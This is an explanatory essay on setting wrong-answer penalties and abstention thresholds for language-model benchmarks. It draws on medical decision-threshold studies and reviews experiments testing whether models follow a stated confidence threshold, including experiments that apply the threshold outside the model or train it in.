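Suppose the right threshold is 90%, for a penalty of 9, but the model uses 50%. Out of 100 questions, it answers 50 and on average gets 37.5 right and 12.5 wrong, for a total of −75 points. At the right threshold it would answer 10, get 9.5 right and 0.5 wrong, and earn 5 points, so the mistake loses 0.80 points per question. With the reverse mistake, using 90% where 50% is right, the model earns 9 points instead of 25 and loses only 0.16 points per question.

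The two mistakes lose such different amounts of points because abstaining always earns 0. An overcautious model can lose no more than it would have earned, which is 0.05 points per question when the right threshold is 90%. A model that is too bold can lose many times that. Even with a threshold of 80%, the model would earn nothing overall, because its 2 wrong answers would cancel the 18 points from its 18 right ones.

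### One threshold for three subjects

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of questions in three subjects, with thresholds of 90%, 50% and 20%. The corresponding penalties are 9, 1 and 0.25. The table shows the points per question that a model can earn in each subject at the right threshold, and the points it loses at each of three thresholds shared by all subjects.

| Right threshold | Best possible score | Loss at 50% | Loss at 53% | Loss at 77% |
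|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The total loss is smallest at a confidence threshold of about 77%, which matches a penalty of 3.4, the average of the three subjects' penalties (9, 1 and 0.25). When the model's confidence has the same spread in every subject, a single threshold gives the same number of right answers in each subject and the same number of wrong ones, so the total loss at a given threshold depends only on the average penalty.

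This compromise loses less than half as much as a threshold of 50%, but in the most demanding subject the model still loses 0.08 points per question. That is more than the 0.05 it could have earned, so it does worse there than a system that never answers. In the most lenient subject, it loses about half of what it could have earned.

On the threshold scale, the total loss is half the sum of the squared gaps, which is smallest at the average of the three thresholds, about 53%. The loss is 0.123 there and 0.125 at 50%, the threshold for a penalty of 1. A defender of the net score could therefore call a penalty of 1 almost the best shared value, while a critic using the penalty scale could say that it loses more than twice as much as necessary.

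The two scales differ in how much a right answer is worth in each subject. The penalty scale gives a right answer the same value everywhere, so one error in the demanding subject cancels nine right answers in any subject. The threshold scale fixes the difference between a right and a wrong answer at 1 point, so a right answer earns 0.1 points in the demanding subject and 0.8 in the lenient one. Someone who considers medical answers at least as valuable as trivia answers would reject those values.

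An author can avoid choosing a scale by measuring every subject in the same unit. In the earlier worked examples, a right drug dose saves $5, a right patch saves 60 minutes and a right trivia answer saves 2 minutes. At $1 per minute, these gains add up to $67. A wrong dose loses $499.50, a wrong patch loses $65.40 (if tests miss 10% of wrong patches) and a wrong trivia answer loses $1, for a total of about $566. If each subject has the same number of questions and the same spread of confidence, the best shared penalty is 566/67, or about 8.4, which gives a confidence threshold of 89%. Averaging the three penalties would give a threshold of 97%, and averaging the three thresholds would give 61%.

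### When confidence is not evenly spread

Real models are unlikely to have evenly spread confidence, so the loss depends on how many questions fall between the two thresholds. The model in an earlier example was 95% sure of 40 answers, 70% sure of 30 and 20% sure of 30. It loses 0.60 points per question if it uses a 50% threshold where 90% is right, and 0.12 if it uses 90% where 50% is right. Both losses come entirely from the 30 answers at 70%. If the model were 95% or 20% sure of those as well, it would lose nothing in either case.

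A shared penalty therefore does little damage when the model's confidence is usually either very high or very low, and more when many answers are uncertain. If confidence varies by subject, the best shared penalty moves towards the one that suits the subject with the most questions near the shared threshold, because a small change in the penalty affects whether the model answers those questions.

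### Different errors in the same subject

Setting a separate penalty for each subject helps only if wrong answers within a subject do similar harm. The elevator example from Kalai and colleagues suggests that they often don't. Overstating an elevator's capacity can lead people to overload it, while understating the capacity makes a few of them wait. A question about when the elevator's manufacturer was founded also belongs to engineering, but a wrong answer is harmless.

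Two answers given with equal confidence can carry different risks. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each of two elevators holding 8 people, and the remaining 30% to the first holding 6 and the second holding 10. If a correct answer earns one point, declining earns zero, overstating the limit loses 20 points and understating it loses half a point, then answering "8" is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 20 = −5.3 points for the first elevator and 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 for the second. The model should answer only the second question. With a single penalty halfway between the two, it should decline both.

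Medical questions vary in the same way. A curious reader's question about which doctor Parkinson's disease is named after might have a penalty of 0.5, as in the trivia example, while the nurse's question about a maximum dose had a penalty of about 100. If a benchmark applied the nurse's penalty to both, a model with evenly spread confidence would lose 0.32 of the 0.33 points it could earn on each question like the reader's.

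Wrong answers to clinical questions also differ from one another. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorts 59 expert-confirmed errors in answers about European heart-disease guidelines. The model gave a wrong numerical cut-off in 25 cases and got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong in 14. Most were near-misses. A slightly wrong cut-off may change the treatment of a patient close to it and make no difference to a patient far from it, but a benchmark deducts the same points in both cases.

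*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) compared the severity of errors across eight subjects. Wang gave 10,000 questions to 21 openly available models and had other models rate each reply from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). On average, severe errors were rarest relative to mild ones in law, where Wang had expected some of the worst errors because models can invent whole court rulings. In law, the number of errors at or above a given severity fell by about 91% with each additional point, compared with 86% in finance. The subjects with the worst errors also differed from model to model, with agreement of 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1.

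This is evidence against guessing the severity of errors from a subject's name, but it doesn't measure the cost ratio. Wang's scale measures how false a reply is, so an invented ruling scores high whether a lawyer cites it in court or a student ignores it. The models that did the rating also agreed only moderately with one another.

The harm of a missing answer also varies within a subject. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. For each of 4,249 possible actions, physicians rated the harm of taking it or, if it was appropriate, of leaving it out. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Following a tested model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

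As in the ten-minute example, the right penalty is lower when a missing answer does more harm, but a medical benchmark with one penalty would treat all these cases alike. The 37% figure probably overstates the harm of abstention, because a physician whose chatbot says "I don't know" can still ask the specialist.

*IatroBench* (2026) also scores the harm of omitted medical help separately from the harm of wrong advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for wrong advice. These averages combine how often a harm occurs with how bad it is, so they don't give a cost ratio either. A version of Claude Opus did the scoring, and Opus was also one of the six models tested.

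### Asking people how bad an error is

An author could replace these assumptions by asking people who face such decisions. Medical researchers have done this for decisions to treat, refer or investigate. The number of false alarms someone accepts for each real case gives the threshold, as it did for prostate biopsies. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) asked 200 British general practitioners how many urgent referrals of patients without cancer they would accept to find one cancer. The median was 33, so the implied threshold is 1/34, or about 3%.

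The table converts the median or overall estimate from five studies into thresholds.

| Decision | People who answered | Trade-off | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate a possible bowel cancer on a scan | 122 patients and professionals | 2,250 false alarms per cancer | 0.04% |
| Refer a patient for suspected bowel cancer | 200 general practitioners | 33 false alarms per cancer | 3% |
| Investigate a possible bowel polyp on a scan | 122 patients and professionals | 6 false alarms per polyp | 14% |
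| Treat a possible blood clot in the lung | 40 participants, nearly all physicians | Benefit 3.18 times the harm | 24% |
| Treat suspected tuberculosis | 242 physicians | A missed case 3 times as bad as a false alarm | 25% |
| Treat a possible relapse of leukemia | 41 participants, nearly all physicians | Benefit equal to the harm | 50% |
| Treat suspected influenza | Clinicians | Estimated from decisions on written cases | 63% |

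The scan figures come from *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013), and the clot and leukemia figures come from the study by Djulbegovic and colleagues. The tuberculosis weights come from *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, and the last row comes from *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*.

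These thresholds run from almost 0% to 63%, and the drug-dose example adds one of 99%, so thresholds within medicine alone span nearly the whole scale. But these decisions are only loosely comparable to answering a question, because a doctor who doesn't act may miss a disease, whereas a person whose chatbot abstains can look elsewhere.

People also disagree about the same case. For the lung clot, individual estimates of the benefit ranged from 0.75 to 49.5 times the harm, which implies thresholds from 57% down to 2%. The median thresholds for the study's six written cases, covering two diseases at three levels of risk, ranged only from 16% to 67%, though the extremes of 40 individuals will naturally be further apart than six medians. An author who consulted a single doctor about the clot could still get almost any threshold below 60%.

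Among the tuberculosis physicians, the median weight for a false alarm was 1 in India and 5 in Pakistan, while a missed case had a weight of 9 in both countries. These weights imply thresholds of 10% in India and 36% in Pakistan. Among the British general practitioners, 17% would accept 90 or more false alarms for one cancer.

### The answer depends on the question

Part of this spread comes from how researchers ask the question. Kostopoulou and colleagues also had the practitioners rate the seriousness of a missed cancer and of an unnecessary referral on separate scales. The difference between the two ratings correlated only weakly (0.26) with the number of false alarms the practitioners would accept, and only the ratings predicted how readily they referred patients in written cases. In the tuberculosis study, the physicians' intuitive weights imply a threshold of 25%, but weights calculated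 from the same physicians' estimates and adjusted for regret imply about 2%.

The 2,250 false alarms per cancer that Boone and colleagues report also partly reflect the study's design. Participants would accept a drop of 45 percentage points in the share of healthy people correctly cleared in exchange for finding 10% more of the cancers. For polyps, they would accept a drop of 15 points. Their choices therefore differed threefold, and the rest of the gap between 2,250 and 6 arises because cancer was 125 times rarer than polyps in the scenarios. Participants saw the actual numbers of false alarms, but some may have reacted mainly to the percentages.

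Some people at first accepted any number of false alarms to find one cancer, but about a third of them set a limit after seeing more about the risks.

Some people find such numbers hard to give. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* asked physicians how many patients they would treat to prevent one blood clot, and excluded answers of 2,000 and 1,000,000 as outliers. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* notes that no method of eliciting such preferences has proved better than the others. Evidence on a particular decision can also be scarce. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review of the treatment threshold for tuberculosis, found only five studies.

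Asking a language model to rate how bad errors are would be cheaper than asking people, but its ratings may differ from theirs. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people and models rated mistakes in image descriptions. With the image visible, people's ratings of color errors and age errors differed by about 20 points, while GPT-4o's differed by about 2.

### Who bears the cost

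The people who choose a penalty often don't bear its consequences. In the scan study, the median patient accepted at least 4,250 false alarms for each additional cancer found, the highest number the study offered, while the median professional accepted 1,250. Each false alarm would lead to a colonoscopy, and participants heard that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. The patients were accepting about 8 perforations per additional cancer, and the professionals 2 or 3. The patients were older and poorer than the professionals, so being patients may not explain the whole difference.

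The general practitioners rated benefits and harms separately for the patient, the health system and themselves. Benefits to the patient predicted their referrals best, and there was no evidence that consequences for the doctors affected referrals. A benchmark author who asked the same doctors only about costs to the health system would get a different penalty.

A similar conflict arises in setting automatic bug checkers for software. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent and found 328 false ones and 105 real bugs, or about 3 to 1. Counting the cases the researchers had to exclude, more than 90% of alarms were false. They attribute this to the checkers being designed to miss as few bugs as possible. But developers have to inspect every alarm by hand, and a second reviewer checks the ones they dismiss,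 so they may prefer a higher threshold for raising an alarm than the designers do.

### Whether the user would notice

The time a false alarm wastes also depends on who receives it. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) notes that the owner of the code can dismiss an irrelevant warning quickly, while someone unfamiliar with the code may need longer. Suppose a real bug report saves 60 minutes, and a false one takes the owner 2 minutes and a newcomer 20. The penalty is then 0.03 for the owner and 0.33 for the newcomer, and the thresholds are 3% and 25%.

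A doctor's checking lowers the penalty only if it removes a larger share of the model's wrong answers than of its right ones. If the doctor ignores half of each, the benefit and the harm both fall by half, so their ratio and the penalty stay the same. If the doctor acts on 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the penalty falls to a quarter.

In a randomized study of 101 physicians by Wu and colleagues, those with access to GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average and often left its valuable recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues also warn that people check accurate systems less, which makes harmful errors harder to notice. If so, the right penalty for the same question could rise as models improve.

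### What data would settle the dispute

Suppose every question has its own right threshold and confidence is evenly spread. By the loss formula, the best shared threshold is then the average of the questions' thresholds, and the average loss is half their *variance* (their average squared distance from that average). Some of the variance comes from differences between the subjects' averages, and the rest from differences among questions within a subject. Separate penalties for each subject can remove only the loss from differences between subjects, so the two parts of the variance need to be measured separately.

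Separate penalties also add a new loss if the author misjudges a subject's average. In the three-subject example, the subjects' thresholds have a standard deviation of 29 percentage points around the shared average. Separate penalties would do better than the shared one as long as the author's estimates were typically off by less than that. With typical errors of 20 percentage points, they would halve the average loss, from 0.04 to 0.02 points per question.

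Errors of that size are plausible because two methods gave thresholds 23 points apart for the same tuberculosis physicians. The seven medical thresholds in the table have a standard deviation of 22 points, not far below the assumed 29 points between subjects. But these seven decisions are not a random sample of medical questions, and the three subject thresholds are assumptions.

A better test would draw questions at random from several subjects and describe who is asking each one and what checks will follow. Several people in the asker's position would then value a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer in one common unit, using each of two methods. Researchers could then separate differences between subjects from differences between questions, raters and methods. The physicians' ratings in NOHARM already cover the harm of both acting and not acting, which is much of what the medical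 part requires. Programmers could supply measured repair times instead of opinions. If thresholds vary more within subjects than between them, describing each question's setting would reduce the loss more than any penalty based on subject.

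## Whether models act on a penalty they are told

A better penalty for each question reduces these losses only if the model acts on it. Suppose an author raises the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90%, and a model declines 60 of 100 questions both times. The change had no effect on how often the model declined, even though declining 60 questions makes it look cautious.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the independent researcher Dongsun Moon separates three requirements for following a stated threshold:

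- Abstaining has to be an available reply.
- The model has to compare the threshold with a probability of being correct.
- That probability has to be informative, so that the answers it rates higher are right more often.

A prompt that allows either an answer or "I abstain" addresses only the first requirement. It can greatly raise the abstention rate even if the threshold has no effect on the model's responses.

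Two checks don't require knowing the model's confidence, but they assume it stays the same when the stated threshold changes. As the threshold rises, the share of questions the model answers should not increase, and the model should not answer a question at 90% that it declined at 50%. Passing both checks doesn't show that the model acts on the threshold, because a model that declines every question also passes.

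### Larger models respond to the number, but loosely

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. They still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they did not abstain enough. In the same study, GPT-5-mini showed a much larger drop in abstention after it was instructed to guess. That instruction includes no threshold for the model to compare with its confidence, so the drop is evidence only about the first requirement.

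Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured confidence separately from the decision to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Each model first answered without being able to abstain, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the options. They then added a fifth option, asking an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice. They told the model to silently estimate its chance of being right and to choose the fifth option if that chance was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

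OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained more when the threshold was higher and less when its confidence was higher, and the two had about equal influence. But it did not follow the rule closely. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to withhold such an answer as to give it. Kumaran and colleagues' fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would withhold it about 30% of the time at a threshold of 20%, and give it about 20% of the time at a threshold of 90%.

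The oracle may explain some of this caution. Advice that is always right is worth more than "I don't know", so a model that accounted for this would have a reason to abstain even when its confidence was above the stated threshold.

Under the rule, 1 extra point of confidence should offset 1 extra point of threshold. It offset 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma also needed a different prompt because, with GPT-4o's wording, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier phase. The study therefore shows that some large models can respond to a threshold when the wording suits them, but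 it is weaker evidence about how a model would respond to the wording a benchmark's author chooses.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it. They altered Gemma's internal activity while it answered, without stating any threshold. Pushing the activity towards the pattern typical of confident answers reduced abstention to 7.0%, and pushing it the other way raised abstention to 66.5%. This is good evidence that some form of confidence within the model affects whether it answers.

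### Flat abstention at penalties up to 100

Wang and colleagues found that models barely responded to the stated penalty and kept answering almost every question even when it was 100. They tested models including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult subset of GPQA, and GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

The models often stated confidences that should have led them to abstain. At penalties of 10 or more, the threshold is at least 91%. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, but its decisions matched the threshold rule only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference. On this evidence, the models failed the second requirement because they did not compare their stated confidence with the threshold. They also did poorly on the third. Across the ten models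 in the main results, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points.

### Twelve small models and the words "I abstain"

Moon varied the threshold and the way of abstaining separately. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each checkpoint answered 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, under the rule Kalai and colleagues used. In half of the runs, the prompt also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

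The table gives the share of questions that models declined. The last three rows are larger or additional models that Moon tested less extensively.

| Model | Rule alone, t = 50% | Rule alone, t = 90% | With "I abstain", t = 50% | With "I abstain", t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
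| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although under the rule a higher threshold should raise abstention.

Abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it could rise by at most 7 points. But four of the additional models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and a higher threshold still raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

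Other changes of wording also mattered more than the number. All but one of these prompts stated a threshold of 75%:

| Added to the question | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Rule as Kalai and colleagues worded it | 20% |
| Rule stated as a loss of 3 points per error | 24% |
| Rule reworded, with the credit for each kind of reply | 35% |
| Instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
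| Original rule and a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule and the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The models abstained more when simply permitted to say "I don't know" than under any version of the rule without the "I abstain" line. An author who compared only the first and last rows might conclude that the models had become much better at following the threshold, although the stated threshold is the same in both.

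The checkpoints also reversed decisions in ways that no fixed confidence could explain, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, this happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for the worst checkpoint. Moon acknowledges that a stated threshold might change a model's confidence and that some of the reversals could be noise.

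A model that abstains equally often at every threshold with the line may still be following the rule. At a threshold of 50%, the released OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, and when told always to answer, it got only 32% of those 483 right. If it judged each of those answers more likely wrong than right, it was following the rule by declining them at every threshold from 50% up. Its mistake would then be misjudging which answers were right.

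The paper is a preprint by one researcher and covers only short factual questions and open models of at most 32 billion parameters. The four main models are also related, since OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same later training. Still, the result for small models has some support elsewhere. When Terven and colleagues stated thresholds from 60% to 95% to an untrained Qwen3-14B, the share of 200 trivia questions it answered fell only from 78% to 75%.

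### Decisions with the probability supplied

A model may fail to follow a threshold because it can't accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right. To remove this difficulty, Moon used a prompt to show a model its own earlier answer, tell it that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, and ask whether to give the answer under the stated rule. A model that follows the rule gives this answer at a threshold of 50% and withholds it at 90%.

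The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A gradual response also scores below 1, but one of Moon's examples, centered on the right thresholds, still scores 0.22. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18. Moon cites a similar result by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues (2025), whose models made better choices when given the decision by itself.

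Two models with 14 billion parameters did better with a supplied probability, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31, on only 20 questions each. But when they answered questions themselves, with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could compare two numbers in a prompt to some extent, but they hardly applied this to their own answers.

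The evidence on the third requirement is less clear. Moon compared the checkpoints' choices of which questions to decline with choices based on *P(True)*, the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. If the checkpoints had declined the same number of questions but chosen those with the lowest P(True), they would have withheld, on average, about 7 fewer right answers per 100 abstentions. The difference varied widely between checkpoints, and the average depended on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts.

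### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid the second requirement by not leaving the model to decide whether to answer. The model always answers, a second step estimates the probability that the answer is right, and ordinary software shows the answer only if the estimate is above the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers shown.

The developer usually needs to recalibrate the estimate. On a set of questions with known answers, the developer records how often the model is right at each level of P(True) and replaces the raw value with that success rate. Moon compared this method with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. Scores are on the threshold scale, where always abstaining earns 0.

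| Threshold | Answered, "I abstain" line | Answered, external threshold | Right among answers, line | Right among answers, external | Score, line | Score, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

At 50%, the external threshold scored higher for all 12 checkpoints, mainly because it let through many more answers that were worth giving. The difference at 75% could be due to chance, and at 90% both methods scored almost the same as never answering. A perfect filter, showing every right answer and no wrong ones, would have scored 0.237 at 50%, 0.119 at 75% and 0.047 at 90%.

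These conditions favored the external threshold, because Moon recalibrated it on questions from the same collection. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the model answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 75% and scored 0.071 below the "I abstain" line, which is worse than never answering. When Moon calibrated it on PopQA and used it on TriviaQA, the model was too cautious but still scored 0.104 above the line at a threshold of 50%. A success rate measured on one set of questions can therefore be badly wrong for another. If a hospital calibrated the filter on general trivia, the filter could show wrong doses that its estimates rate as safe.

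Terven and colleagues improved the second step by training a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to recognize right answers. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered was 30.9% with their selector and 20.2% with a recalibrated P(True) filter, and the error rate among those answers was 14.5% with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector also beat the filter but still scored slightly below zero. It had been trained only on TriviaQA, so it had the same problem as Moon's filter.

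An external threshold can also help without training or recalibration. When Wang and colleagues applied the right threshold to models' stated confidence, all ten models in their main results scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. None of the ten reached zero, the score a system would get by never answering.

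### Training on stated thresholds

A model trained to apply the threshold itself may not apply it correctly at values it has not seen. Moon trained OLMo 3 on about 2,300 trivia questions, with the threshold in the prompt set to either 50% or 90%. Each training example showed an answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold. It should have answered more at 30%, a threshold it had not seen, but it answered only 17%.

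Training on four thresholds instead of two largely removed this error. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and it almost never reversed a decision in the wrong direction. At 75%, it still did no better than always abstaining. The behavior was also fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the 75% prompt made the model answer 93% of the questions.

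Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They based the reward on the threshold stated in the prompt. Training reduced the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered from 79.4% to 27.6% and raised its average score from −0.141 to just above zero. The model learned to abstain, but raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share it answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The same change produced a 2.2-point reduction in a second version, which was rewarded as if the threshold were always 75%.

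The reward calculation suggests one reason. On the threshold scale, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowers the reward by 0.20 points for both right and wrong answers. Training compares each reply with the average of the other replies to the same question, so the 0.20 cancels out if every reply is an answer. The model can learn about the threshold only from groups that include at least one abstention. Terven and colleagues do not claim that this explains their results.

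The studies Moon summarizes also give mixed results. Jiayun Wu and colleagues (2025) put the threshold in the prompt during reinforcement learning, but the model's decisions remained insensitive to it. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that one model trained on many penalties responded weakly to them, while models each trained on a single penalty did better than an external threshold at high penalties. A hospital with a fixed penalty could use a model trained on that penalty alone, but a benchmark that uses several penalties with the same model needs one trained on many.

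### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Most of the models that Kalai and Kumaran and their colleagues tested are much larger than Moon's. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when given the probability. But Gemini 3 Flash and the large DeepSeek-V3.2 were among the models that barely adjusted in the study by Wang and colleagues, so size alone does not ensure that a model adjusts.

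The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues told models to estimate their confidence first, stated the threshold as a percentage and gave abstention its own numbered option. Wang and colleagues stated a penalty, so a model had to work out that if it loses 100 points per error, it should answer only when it is 99% confident. The difference in prompts can't be the whole explanation either, because Moon's small models ignored thresholds stated as percentages.

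The studies also measured responses differently. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the threshold influences decisions at all, while Wang and colleagues measured how far decisions fall short of the best policy. GPT-4o's gradual response is a clear statistical effect, but the model would still lose many points under the scoring rule. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, as the four frontier models did.

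### A test for current frontier models

None of these experiments includes the models that now lead AA-Omniscience, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1. A useful test would ask each model the same 1,000 questions at five stated thresholds, with and without a line naming the abstention reply. It would repeat every condition three times to separate real reversals from chance. This would require 30,000 answers per model, fewer than Kalai and colleagues collected. The questions should range from easy to very hard, so that the model's confidence often falls between the thresholds.

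The most informative answers are those that a model gives at one threshold and withholds at the next. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions at a 50% threshold and only 40 of those 60 at 75%. If it follows the rule and its confidence is accurate, it was between 50% and 75% confident in each of the 20 answers it dropped, so about 10 to 15 of them should be right. If only 4 are right, the model responded to the threshold but was overconfident. If it drops almost no answers, even though a recalibrated estimate puts many of them between 50% and 75%, it did not apply the threshold.

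The author could also apply an external threshold, calibrated on different questions, to the same answers. If the model's own decisions score at least as well, stating the penalty is enough. If the external threshold scores clearly higher, the author would do better to collect an answer and a confidence for every question and apply the penalty afterward.
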